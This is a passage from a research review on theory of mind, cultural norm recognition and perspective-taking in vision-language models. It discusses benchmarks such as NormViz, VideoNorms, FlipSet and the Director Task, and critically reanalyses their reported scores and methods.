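On the goal questions, however, GPT-5.4 scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while people scored 88.5%. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models do better on intentions than on beliefs. Many of the goal questions require working out why someone with a particular belief is searching in a particular place. GPT-5.4 may be able to state the belief but not use it, like the models that correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mouldy crisps.

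On this evidence, most failures are failures to track who has had access to which facts. Models can correctly identify what happened and still get people's beliefs about it wrong. With pictures, visual perception matters too, but more for working out whether the father can see the cookies than for recognising them. Models also fail at suppression, though some of these failures may arise because the model doesn't separately track what the other person knows and uses its own information instead. The most direct evidence that tracking is the main problem comes from GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment with pictures.

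### What a correct answer shows

A model that answers a false-belief question correctly might have some concept of belief, or it might only detect that information is out of date. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigated this by examining the internals of two text models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matched story, she watches it move.

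The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one story into the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In Qwen, two largely separate groups of heads affected the answer. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, signals whether Alice's information is out of date, and the other, in later layers, retrieves the location. When both the state of Alice's belief and the right answer changed, the sum of the two groups' separate effects predicted their combined effect almost perfectly (*r* = 0.98).

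Sahin and colleagues then replaced Alice with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after the move, and asked where the photograph shows it. Like a belief, a photograph can be out of date, but it involves no mind. A third version used the programming language Python, in which one command makes an independent copy of a list and another gives the same list a second name. If the original list changes, the copy keeps the old values, while the second name refers to the changed list.

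Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three versions. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.90 with those for code. The researchers also worked out how the heads' activity changes when a photograph is out of date, then imposed that change while the model answered questions about Alice. This shifted the answers slightly more than a change taken from belief stories did. A change taken from code was 75% as strong. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The change taken from beliefs had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code.

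Memorised retellings of the Sally–Anne story are a poor explanation for these results, because they would not help with Python. The results also seem to differ from findings about the human brain, where the right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many researchers take this as a sign of specialised machinery.

A model that relies on general machinery isn't necessarily cheating, because a belief is a representation of the world that can be out of date. A system that handles outdated representations well has part of what it needs to reason about beliefs. But beliefs also change in ways that photographs don't. The son may open the drawer and find it empty, hear from a cousin that his mother has the envelope, or guess that she took it. Sahin and colleagues did not test beliefs that change repeatedly or beliefs about other beliefs.

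They also measured the model at the end of the prompt, after it had read the whole story. The results therefore don't show how it inferred that Alice missed the move, the step that seems to cause GPT-4o trouble. The researchers don't rule out other heads that deal only with beliefs. They caution that their stories follow three simple templates, and cite earlier work in which GPT-4o scored 9% on more varied stories chosen to be difficult. It is unknown whether the same heads are involved when a picture shows the real location.

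### False belief in different cultures

Children in very different societies come to understand false beliefs, but not always at the same age. In 2005, Tara Callaghan and co-workers gave children the same false-belief test in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and found that they began to pass at around age five in every country. In a 2008 meta-analysis of studies of Chinese and North American children, David Liu and co-workers found that development followed a similar course in both groups, but the timing differed between communities by two years or more. The findings may differ partly because the meta-analysis pooled studies with different procedures.

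Al Nazi and colleagues cite a larger 2024 meta-analysis by Chi-Lin Yu and Henry Wellman that covers theory of mind more broadly. It found a common sequence, from understanding that people want different things to understanding that they can hide their feelings. In between, children in some cultures grasp that people can hold different beliefs before they grasp that someone may not know a fact, while in other cultures the order is reversed.

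In Samoa and several other Pacific societies, people tend to avoid saying what someone else is thinking because they believe nobody can know another person's mind. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble tested Samoan children in 2013 and found that most did not pass a false-belief task until about eight. The children may have developed the ability later, or they may have found it strange that an adult asked them to say what somebody thought. Al Nazi and colleagues cite Mele Taumoepeau's related argument (2025) that the way parents talk about mental states reflects their culture's norms of communication. In a test with a culture-specific answer key, the most appropriate reply in such a community might be that one can't know, an option that multiple-choice questions rarely offer.

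For most questions about location, the right answer should not depend on culture. A son who didn't see the envelope being moved from the drawer will think it is still there, whether he lives in Samoa or Canada. Culture has more effect on whether he could have seen the move and what he would take for granted. If custom keeps men and women in separate rooms during a wake, a viewer who knows this can infer that the son missed the move, even if nobody says so and the camera never shows him leaving.

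EgoToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM do not vary culture, so they do not test whether models follow beliefs equally well in different cultural settings. Ego4D's footage is advertised as coming from around the world, but Li and colleagues report no scores by country. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists other video tests, including MOMENTS, which has more than 2,300 questions, and ToMCAT, which shows children solving puzzles with help from a robot.

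A tester could fill the gap by filming the wake twice with the same actors and the same movement of the envelope, changing only the custom about who sits where. The tester would ask whether the son saw the move and then where he thinks the envelope is. A model that got the first question wrong would probably lack the cultural knowledge, while one that got only the second wrong would have trouble inferring the son's belief.

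## Social norms: seeing an act and knowing whether it offends

A viewer can ask three questions about the guest who wore a bright red jacket to the funeral, and answering each requires a different kind of information.

| Question | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Is red acceptable at a Chinese funeral? | Knowing the norm |
| Is anyone in this photograph breaking that norm? | Seeing the breach |
| Did the guest know she was breaking it? | Inferring what she knew |

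A guidebook is enough to answer the first question, and comparing it with the photograph answers the second. Only the third answer depends on what the guest thinks. The same photograph could show a faux pas, an offence she didn't intend, if she came straight from the airport expecting a birthday lunch, or an insult if she had quarrelled with the dead man and picked the jacket that morning.

Only the third question needs theory of mind. Predicting that the family will be upset also concerns feelings, but a viewer can make that prediction by applying the rule, without working out anything about these particular relatives.

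Psychologists designed the classic faux pas test to distinguish unintended offence from rudeness. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives the example of a guest who tells her hosts that she likes all cakes except apple pie, not realising that they have baked one for her. The tester asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what they said, and whether the speaker knew or remembered the awkward fact, along with a simple comprehension question. Only the question about the speaker's knowledge separates a faux pas from rudeness, and GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer to it in the study by Strachan and colleagues. The main picture and video tests of norms cover the breach itself but not what the person responsible knew.

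### Two plates of fish

*NormViz*, released in September 2026 by the group behind the gesture study, contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a ceramic plate decorated with koi carp, with four fish in one image and three in the other. Three has no special meaning, but four is offensive because the Japanese word for it, *shi*, sounds like the word for death.

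The model receives one image at a time, with the name of the country, and labels the behaviour as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if both labels are correct. To label the koi pair correctly, it has to count the fish and interpret the number, so the test combines the first two questions about the red jacket. The test includes no question about whether the guest knew what four fish would suggest.

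*NormViz* took its norms from three existing text collections. GPT-4o rewrote them, discarded those that a picture can't show, and wrote descriptions of scenes. A custom about which family gives the tea set at a wedding fails this filter, because nobody can tell from a picture whose family is holding it. Image generators then produced most of the pictures. Up to three local annotators judged each of the 8,456 candidate pairs, and *NormViz* kept about 39% of the pairs. It dropped a pair if an image didn't match its description, if the annotators couldn't agree, or if both images got the same label, so the 39% figure doesn't directly measure how much people disagreed.

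### What a pair accuracy of 25% means

Gemini 3 Flash (2025) had the highest pair accuracy of the 21 models, at 25.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) and GPT-5.2 (2025) effectively tied, at 23.0% and 22.7%. The same Qwen model scored 93.9% on CulturalToM-VQA.

These figures look worse than they are to anyone used to four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. Here, what guessing earns depends on how the model guesses:

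- Giving every image the same label scores 0%, because the two images in a pair always have different labels. PaliGemma 2 (2024) scored exactly that.
- Choosing at random among the three labels scores 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%.
- Choosing at random between "meaningful" and "neutral" scores about 16%. These two labels make up 63.7% of the pairs, and the guesser gets a quarter of those right.

Twelve of the 21 models scored below 16%. Gemini 3 Flash was nine points above it.

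A model would also get a pair accuracy of 25% if it labelled half of all single images correctly and its errors were independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). In practice the errors are probably linked, because models tend to give two similar images the same label, and at least one of those labels must be wrong. If Gemini 3 Flash got one image right in every pair it failed, its accuracy on single images would be 25.3% + 74.7%/2, or about 63%. So pair accuracy can be low even when a model labels most images correctly. The test is scored by pairs so that a model that can't tell four fish from three doesn't get half marks.

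The upper end of the scale is harder to determine because the paper reports no human score. Annotators had to get four out of five unusually clear pairs right to qualify, but that is weak evidence of how people would do on ordinary pairs. Each label in the answer key needed only a majority vote. If every vote had been two to one, an average annotator would match the key on two-thirds of the images and, if disagreements were independent, on both images in only 44% of the pairs. The true figure is presumably well above this worst case, but people may not be able to get a perfect score either.

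### Misread pictures or misjudged customs

A model could fail on the koi plate because it miscounted the fish or because it didn't know about the number four. To find out which problem was more common, the *NormViz* team added a short description to each image, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". They then removed the image and left only the description. These are the pair accuracies, in percent:

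| Model | Image | Image and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 19.6 | 28.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |

GPT-5.2 doubled its score when a text description replaced the picture. This means that for at least 22.6% of the pairs, it could judge the behaviour correctly but didn't do so from the image. It still failed on more than half of the pairs when given the description, so poor vision can't fully explain its failures.

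The team concludes that judging the norm is harder than seeing the act. The experiment supports this only loosely, as they partly acknowledge when they call the results generous upper bounds. A description also picks out the detail that matters, since few people would mention that a plate has four fish on it unless the number were important. It would therefore help even a model that had counted the fish correctly but thought nothing of the number. Conversely, some of the remaining errors may come from debatable labels rather than ignorance of the custom, and the annotators labelled the images, not the descriptions.

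Most models also did worse with both the image and the description than with the description alone. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 12 points lower. The team suggests that models connect images and text poorly where culture is involved, so the image acts as noise. Pair scoring may add to the effect, because two almost identical images could lead a model to give the same answer twice.

### How much of the test is about offence?

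Only 36% of the pairs contain an offensive act. In the rest, the model has to tell a meaningful act from a neutral one, which is difficult because the prompt asks for the "social acceptability" of the behaviour and both kinds of act are acceptable. One Korean annotator might call pouring a drink with both hands a meaningful sign of respect, and another might call it ordinary manners. The low overall scores therefore partly reflect a distinction that matters less in daily life than whether an act will offend someone.

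The F1 scores for each label, which count both misses and false alarms, are more useful. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score a model would get on each label by giving that label to every image. Such a model would score zero on the other two labels.

| Model | Meaningful | Offensive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 17.9 | 60.0 |
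| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.3 | 13.8 | 58.7 |
| Same label for every image | 56 | 31 | 60 |

Gemini 3 Flash is much better than the others at recognising offence. GPT-5.2 scores about the same as Gemini on whole pairs, but it is worse at recognising offence than a model that calls everything offensive.

GPT-5.2's score for offence rose from 17.9 to 56.5 when it read descriptions, so it seems to have knowledge of many of these taboos but to miss them in pictures. The positivity bias found in other tests is another possible cause, but a simple bias against calling anything offensive should have kept the score low with descriptions too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only to 29.9, so such a bias or missing knowledge remains plausible for the smaller model.

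Another worry is that 93% of the pairs contain computer-generated or computer-edited images, which may show a custom wrongly or more clearly than a photograph would. The second problem looks more serious, because models did worse on real photographs. Gemini 3 Flash's average F1 fell from 58.4 on newly generated images to 37.0 on photographs, and GPT-5.2's fell from 47.0 to 40.5. The roughly 236 pairs of photographs are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's lead doesn't carry over to them.

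### Countries

*NormViz* reports that models struggle most with countries in the Global South. For Kenya and India, 17 of the 21 models scored below their own average, and for Indonesia 16 did. But the United States came next, tied with China, Peru and Vietnam at 15 models. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the easiest countries, so the pattern is hard to describe as a gap between the West and everywhere else.

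The American result is also imprecise because the United States has only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam. A score of 20% on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points. Countries may differ, too, in how many of their pairs involve offence. If Kenya's pairs contain more taboos than Brazil's, models would score lower on Kenya even if they knew both countries equally well.

### What training taught the models

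The team also generated 64,000 training images with written explanations. They took the customs from a collection extracted from web pages and removed those that matched a norm in the test. Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's pair accuracy from 14.9% to 27.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 19.6% to 26.7%, putting both small models above Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model improved most in southern and south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 points, but got 11.5 points worse on Argentina.

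The models may have learned more about the labels than about the customs. To check for leaks, the team also trained them on new pictures of the same norms that appear in the test. The 4B model then scored 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on unrelated norms, and the 8B model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If the main obstacle were missing facts about particular customs, this training should have helped much more.

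The best training run suggests the same conclusion. Its images were 35% meaningful, 50% neutral and 15% offensive, fairly close to the test's 39%, 43% and 18%. The 4B model's F1 for neutral images rose from 41.3 to 62.6, as one would expect if it had learned when "neutral" is the test's correct answer. Its F1 for offensive images rose from 12.1 to 29.8, still no better than it would get by calling every image offensive.

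Models do far better with familiar rules. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on norms such as knocking before entering and not littering. GPT-4o answered 98.75% of the questions correctly when it read the stories and 92.5% when it saw them as four-panel comic strips. In half of the stories, a bystander scolds, advises or punishes the person who broke the rule, which makes the breach obvious. The picture of the koi plate has no such cue, because nobody in it reacts to the number of fish.

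### VideoNorms: the same task in two cultures

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares American and Chinese norms using 15-second clips from four American television series, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four Chinese ones, including *Home with Kids* and *The Best Partner*. Gemini 2.0 Pro generated a norm for each clip and labeled whether the characters followed it. Three annotators from the relevant country then corrected the output.

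In the main task, the model receives the clip, a transcript and the norm, and decides whether the characters followed or broke it. Because the question states the norm, the task tests whether a model can recognize a breach rather than whether it knows the culture. All seven models were open and dated from 2024 and 2025. InternVL3.5 had the best average F1 on American clips (70.4), and LLaVA-OneVision had the best on Chinese clips (63.0). Varimalla and colleagues conclude that models do worse on Chinese culture than on American culture, and worse at detecting broken norms than followed ones.

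Both conclusions depend heavily on how often characters break norms in the clips. They did so in 39% of the American cases but only 20% of the Chinese ones. F1 for a label tends to fall as the label becomes rarer, even if the model finds the same share of cases, because false alarms outnumber correct detections more easily. With the F1 for both labels and the share of broken norms, we can work out what share of each kind a model recognised, provided that it answered every question:

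| InternVL3.5 | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, as published | 70.4 | 59.0 |
| Broken norms it recognised | 69% | 77% |
| Followed norms it recognised | 73% | 60% |
| Average of the two shares | 71% | 68% |

The published gap of 11 points shrinks to about three. Across all seven models, the average of the two shares is 64% for American clips and 65% for Chinese ones, so there is almost no cultural gap. Broken norms also weren't generally harder to detect. On the Chinese clips, five of the seven models recognised a larger share of the broken norms than of the followed ones, and their main error was reporting breaches that hadn't happened.

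The Chinese answer key is also less reliable. Annotators changed 42–53% of Gemini's proposed answers for the Chinese series, compared with 18–26% for the American ones. Their agreement on whether characters had followed a norm (multi-rater kappa) was 0.27–0.45 for the Chinese series and 0.59–0.76 for the American ones. Gemini's proposed answers were clearly worse for Chinese television, which is better evidence of a cultural weakness than the models' scores on the main task.

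Other parts of the test were harder for every model. When the models had to name the norm themselves, GPT-5 rated their answers below 3 on average on a five-point scale. They were also worse at citing gestures, looks and posture as evidence than at citing dialogue. In *Suits*, a lawyer can politely agree to a request while visibly resenting it, and a model that relies on the transcript would miss the resentment.

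### Newer models and first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the human comparison that *NormViz* lacks. Its 1,853 questions are about clips from Ego4D and often involve conflicting norms. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person with the camera has to weigh helping against keeping a safe distance. People scored 92.4% at choosing both the best action and the best reason for it, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), scored 53.7%. Without the video, Gemini scored 22.1%, less than the 25.3% from always picking the same option, partly because Rezaei and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer without the video.

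GPT-4o did worse on this test with a written description (21.0%) than with the video (39.8%), the reverse of its result on *NormViz*. A model had written these descriptions without being told which detail would matter. The contrast suggests that the *NormViz* descriptions helped partly by pointing to the relevant detail. Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to judgments about norms and less than 25% to perception. But their test has a single answer key, so it can't measure whether a model adjusts its judgment to the culture.

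Results from late 2026 suggest that stronger models still have trouble noticing violations of etiquette. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, gave 45 models first-person videos of everyday encounters, many of them in shops and markets. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 at judging whether a completed exchange had followed etiquette but 0.494 at detecting violations. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.903 and 0.525. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from 2025, had the best score for detecting violations, at 0.589. Violations are rare in these videos, which may lower the scores, as it did with the Chinese television clips.

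Models are also better at recognising a breach when asked about it than at avoiding one unprompted. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes. In one, the model has to plan a route across a road and can either use the crossing or cut through traffic. The instructions don't mention any rule. The models reached their goals 67.4% of the time but followed the relevant norm only 24.7% of the time.

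Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the exact rule improved it further. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap with the mouldy crisps, where models had the relevant fact but didn't use it until reminded. Zhao and colleagues also tested three other kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro: a list of five general norms retrieved from a large collection, a description of the relevant objects and their locations with no rule attached, and a short hint that a separate model, trained for the purpose, wrote from the picture and the errand. The description and the hint both helped more than the list. For everyday rules like these, the model seems to have learned what people expect but overlooked the crossing.

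## Perspective: what others see and know, and how views are combined

If a card showing the digit 6 lies flat on a table, a person sitting opposite sees a 9. Working out that she can see the card is Level 1 perspective-taking, and working out that she sees a 9 is Level 2. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that children master Level 1 first. Adults follow a person's line of sight to judge quickly whether she can see an object. To judge how it looks to her, they mentally rotate what they see, which takes effort.

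She can know about things she does not see. If she turns to the window, she no longer sees the card but still knows it is there. She may also know about a second card that she slipped under a book earlier, so she can ask for something out of her sight.

Perspective coordination means keeping track of what several people each see, know or believe, and combining these views. Suppose a man sits next to you and a woman sits across the table. Two cards lie between you, one that reads 6 from your side and one that reads 9. She asks the man for the nine, and he picks up the card that looks like a 9 to him but a 6 to her. To understand why she will object, you have to keep both views in mind and notice that he overlooked hers.

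### A monkey behind a card

Level 2 was already the odd one out in the Omni-Perspective results, but in three-dimensional scenes a model can also fail because it misjudges depth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, therefore used flat strings of characters. Each picture in their test, FlipSet, shows a card with a string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options:

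- the string turned by 180 degrees ("18"), which is the right answer
- the string as the camera sees it ("81")
- a look-alike ("78")
- an unrelated string ("87")

Wang and colleagues gave 28 strings in 12 answer orders to 103 publicly available models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, none of them GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The average score was 9.0%, the best was 33.9%, and 91.3% of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The models gave the camera's view in 75.9% of their answers. Wang and colleagues also describe this figure as a share of errors, but the published categories add up to 100% only as shares of all answers. The camera's view accounts for about 83% of errors.

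A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance. Random guessing would get about 25% of the 336 questions right, give or take five points. A model that scores 9% must favor a particular wrong option, and here we can tell which one from the options. Unusable answers don't explain the low score, because they made up only 1.6% of the total.

The size of the bias is less certain, because the answer key doesn't fit the scene. Wang and colleagues describe a card that stands upright, with the monkey facing its back. From there the monkey would see blank paper or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image. The key gives the string as someone would see it from across a flat table, which is upside down. The mirrored and upside-down versions are nearly the same for "81" but differ for many letters. When the card showed "q", a DeepSeek model answered that it would look like "p" from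 the opposite side. That is the correct mirror image, but the answer in the key was "b". Wang and colleagues don't report a human score on the same pictures, which would show whether people also read the scene as if the card lay flat.

Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4% at recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1% at rotating the string with no monkey involved, and 10.3% at giving the monkey's view. They conclude that models have the two component skills but can't combine them. That conclusion is too strong for most models, since 26.1% is barely above chance. These models seem able to recognise that the view differs but unable to rotate the string, so they copy it instead.

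The strongest evidence that models fail to combine these two skills comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B. Both always recognised that the views differ and got about half of the rotations right, but they gave the monkey's view correctly only 34% and 31% of the time.

### Turning the person around

Prunty and colleagues avoided the upright card by showing a room from above. A person stands in the room, and on the floor is a symbol that reads as 6 from one side and 9 from the other. They turned the person through a full circle, so the person's view sometimes matched the viewer's and sometimes opposed it. In pilot tests, models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow.

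The table gives percent accuracy, first when the two views were within 45 degrees of each other and then when they were nearly opposite. The last column covers scenes with two symbols on the floor and a question that names one side.

| Model | Can the person see the symbol? | Which symbol does the person see? | Which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 40 → 74 | 82 → 7 | 75 → 2 |
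| GPT-4o (2024) | 70 → 78 | 31 → 54 | 75 → 2 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 99 → 98 | 45 → 57 | 80 → 28 |
| o3 (2025) | 77 → 75 | about 35 → 72 | 77 → 31 |

In the middle column, only GPT-4o-mini behaves like the models in FlipSet, reading the symbol as it appears in the picture. The other three got fewer than half of the symbols right when the views nearly matched. Reading the symbol straight off the picture would have given the right answer in those cases, so it can't explain their errors. They may have flipped symbols that didn't need flipping, perhaps because the instructions warned that a 6 can look like a 9. Some of o3's answers were also invalid.

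Accuracy for o3 and o4-mini tended to peak when the views matched or were exactly opposite, and to dip at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which the model swaps left and right or turns a 6 into a 9 but can't handle other angles. "Egocentric bias" therefore doesn't fully describe the Level 2 errors, at least in these four models. Level 1 was easier for o4-mini, which got 81–99% of the visibility questions right at every angle, but the other models were far from reliable even at Level 1.

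### The Director Task

Working out a view is only useful if it affects what one does. Psychologists test this with the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and co-workers introduced in 2000:

1. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a set of open shelves. Some compartments have a back, so only the participant can see what is in them.
2. The shelves hold three candles of different sizes, and the smallest is in a compartment with a back.
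3. The director asks for "the small candle".
4. The director can't mean the smallest candle, so the participant should move the smaller of the two that both of them can see.

Reaching for the hidden candle is an egocentric error that adults also make. In a 2004 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, six-year-olds reached for the hidden object 52% of the time and adults 24%.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on twelve computer-generated scenes, each with three coloured blocks, one of them behind a partition. The models answered without reasoning first. They correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but moved the correct block only 12.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) moved the correct block in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) in one, and the other seven models in none. When the researchers removed the partition, the seven models they retested got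 at least 11 of the 12 right, so the models could compare sizes and follow the instruction.

Accuracy rose to 59.3% when the same prompt included a preliminary question about what the director could see. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct scenes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. The improvement looks similar to the effect of the reminders in SimpleToM.

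Prunty and colleagues found a similar weakness with a grid of 16 compartments. o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when the director's view made no difference to the answer, but 37% of the time when a better-fitting object was hidden from the director. Models also did badly in the same conditions when they received the grid as text, so the problem isn't only visual.

### When the question changes the answer

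In October 2026, Guo, Ren and colleagues argued in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* that asking a model what the director sees may itself change which block the model moves. This challenges the usual conclusion that a model can't use the director's perspective if it correctly reports what the director sees and then moves the wrong block.

They made 160 scenes in which a partition hides the largest of three or four numbered blocks. The director says "move the largest block", and the model states which block it will move. In half of the comparison, the prompt first asks which blocks the director can see. Each model answered every scene five times. These are some of the results for models from 2026, in percent of replies:

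| Model | Right block, move only | Right block, asked about the view first | Hidden block, move only | Hidden block, asked about the view first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 80 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 91 | 6 | 4 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91 | 47 | 7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 8 | 37 | 78 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86 | 88 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 51 | 25 | 42 |

Asking what the director could see made most of these models perform worse, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found. Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 points more often when asked this question, although they mostly reported the director's view correctly. The most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, answered only the version with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

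Guo and colleagues think that asking about the director's view first changes how models interpret the next question. "Which number will you move?" can then sound like a request for the model's own view. Several checks support this. When the first question was instead how many blocks are on the table, hidden-block choices changed by at most about five points in the GPT models. Asking about the view first hardly mattered when the second question was which block the director meant. After the question about the director's view, Qwen chose a hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases its written reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see.

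The researchers then added a sentence explaining that the director neither knows about nor refers to blocks out of view. The share of replies that gave a correct report but then chose a hidden block fell below 1% in every model. Models still didn't always choose correctly, because they often picked the visible block with the largest number painted on it, misreading "largest" rather than failing to take the director's perspective.

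This criticism doesn't account for the 12.0%, because Zhang and colleagues asked for the report and the move in separate prompts. But the two studies got very different results from the same model. Without a question about the director's view, GPT-5.5 moved the right block in none of Zhang and colleagues' scenes but in 93% of its replies to Guo and colleagues. The clearest difference is that the model could reason before answering in the later study. The pictures and wording also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

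There is therefore still a gap between reporting a perspective and using it, but it is narrower than the earlier figures suggest. The gap is large in several models that answer without reasoning. In the strongest reasoning models, and in scenes with only a few blocks, it mostly disappears when the prompt is clear. The drop in o3's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because o3 was told that the director wanted an item the director could see. However, nobody asked o3 which items the director could see, so it may have failed to work that out rather than failed to use it.

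### Mistaking a shared view for shared understanding

Two people can see the same thing and still misunderstand each other. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models notice such misunderstandings. They used recorded conversations in which one person describes a route and the other draws it. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ slightly. If one map shows two parked vans and the other shows one, they can both talk about "the parked van" without realizing they mean different vans.

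The recordings contain 13,077 such expressions from 128 conversations. For each one, the model had to decide whether the two people currently understood it in the same way. They did in 72.1% of cases. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), in percent:

| | No maps | Both maps | Follower's map only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that the meaning was shared | 51.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| Correct when it was shared | 59.0 | 82.2 | 87.2 |
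| Correct when it was not shared | 67.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark on the maps as evidence that the speakers have agreed on it. Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect as the maps themselves, while blank images made the model answer "no" most of the time. So the maps' content matters more than their visual format.

With both maps, though, the model answered "shared" about as often as it should have, and its average accuracy on the two kinds of case rose from 63% to 67%. The evidence that the model overestimated shared understanding is stronger when it had only one map. With the follower's map alone, it recognised 25.5% of the 239 outright misunderstandings, down from 47.3% with no map.

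The result doesn't hold for every model. Of the four others, which were also small and open, Qwen3-VL-4B became less likely to answer "shared" when given the maps. The two Gemma models became more likely to give that answer, but still gave it far less often than was correct. They also had more trouble reading the maps.

### Several people in one house

The speakers in the map task never need to act on the model's judgments. Tests with several agents, such as the early MuMA-ToM, add that step. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026), released in November, is effectively MuMA-ToM's successor. Its 1,172 questions are also set in simulated homes, but what each person knows depends on where they stood, which way they faced and what blocked their view.

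In one example, the model watches through the eyes of someone who has seen four books. Another person, who has seen only two of them, asks for "the book on the table". The model has to work out which books that person knows about. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the 14 tasks, where "you" is the person through whose eyes the model sees:

| Question | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
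|---|---|---|---|
| Which object can the other person see? | 82 | 75 | 53 |
| What has the other person seen so far? | 42 | 61 | 36 |
| What does the other person believe after you move an object? | 43 | 23 | 20 |
| Which places does the other person think you have ruled out? | 38 | 41 | 28 |
| Which object should you fetch, so that you don't both go for the same one? | 69 | 71 | 67 |

These three models are among the strongest of late 2026, and all did better at judging what someone can see than at working out what that person knows or believes. The comparison is rough because the tasks use different answer formats, some tasks require a complete list with no mistakes, and the fourth question has only 29 items. On CulturalToM-VQA, by contrast, multi-agent reasoning was one of the easier tasks.

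Yin and colleagues then replaced the videos with complete written records of where everyone was, where they looked and what they did. On a sample of 280 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. Part of the gain may come from information the videos didn't show, but the gain still suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out from video who saw what.

Uncertainty remained a problem even with the records. When someone has moved one of two identical objects, a person who saw only part of the move may not know which one moved. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in only 5 of 14 cases and attributed a definite belief to the person in the other nine. On another task it made the opposite mistake, answering "unsure" to all 20 questions although ten had a definite answer.

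One small experiment illustrates the gap between reporting a perspective and using it. The model and a partner must each fetch one object at the same time, without talking. The partner saw where one object went and will go there, so the model should choose the other cabinet. GPT-6 was asked to predict the partner's choice and to plan its own move in separate prompts. It predicted the partner's choice correctly in two versions of the scene, but chose the same cabinet for itself in both, so it would have collided with the partner in one. The objection from Guo and colleagues doesn't apply because the prompts were separate, but two videos are too few to measure the gap.

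### Culture and perspective in people

In 2007, Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar gave the Director Task to 20 Chinese and 20 American participants. The director might say "move the block" when the participant could see two blocks and the director only one. The Americans looked more often at the block hidden from the director and took longer to settle on the right one. Wu and Keysar attributed the difference to a Chinese emphasis on attending to others.

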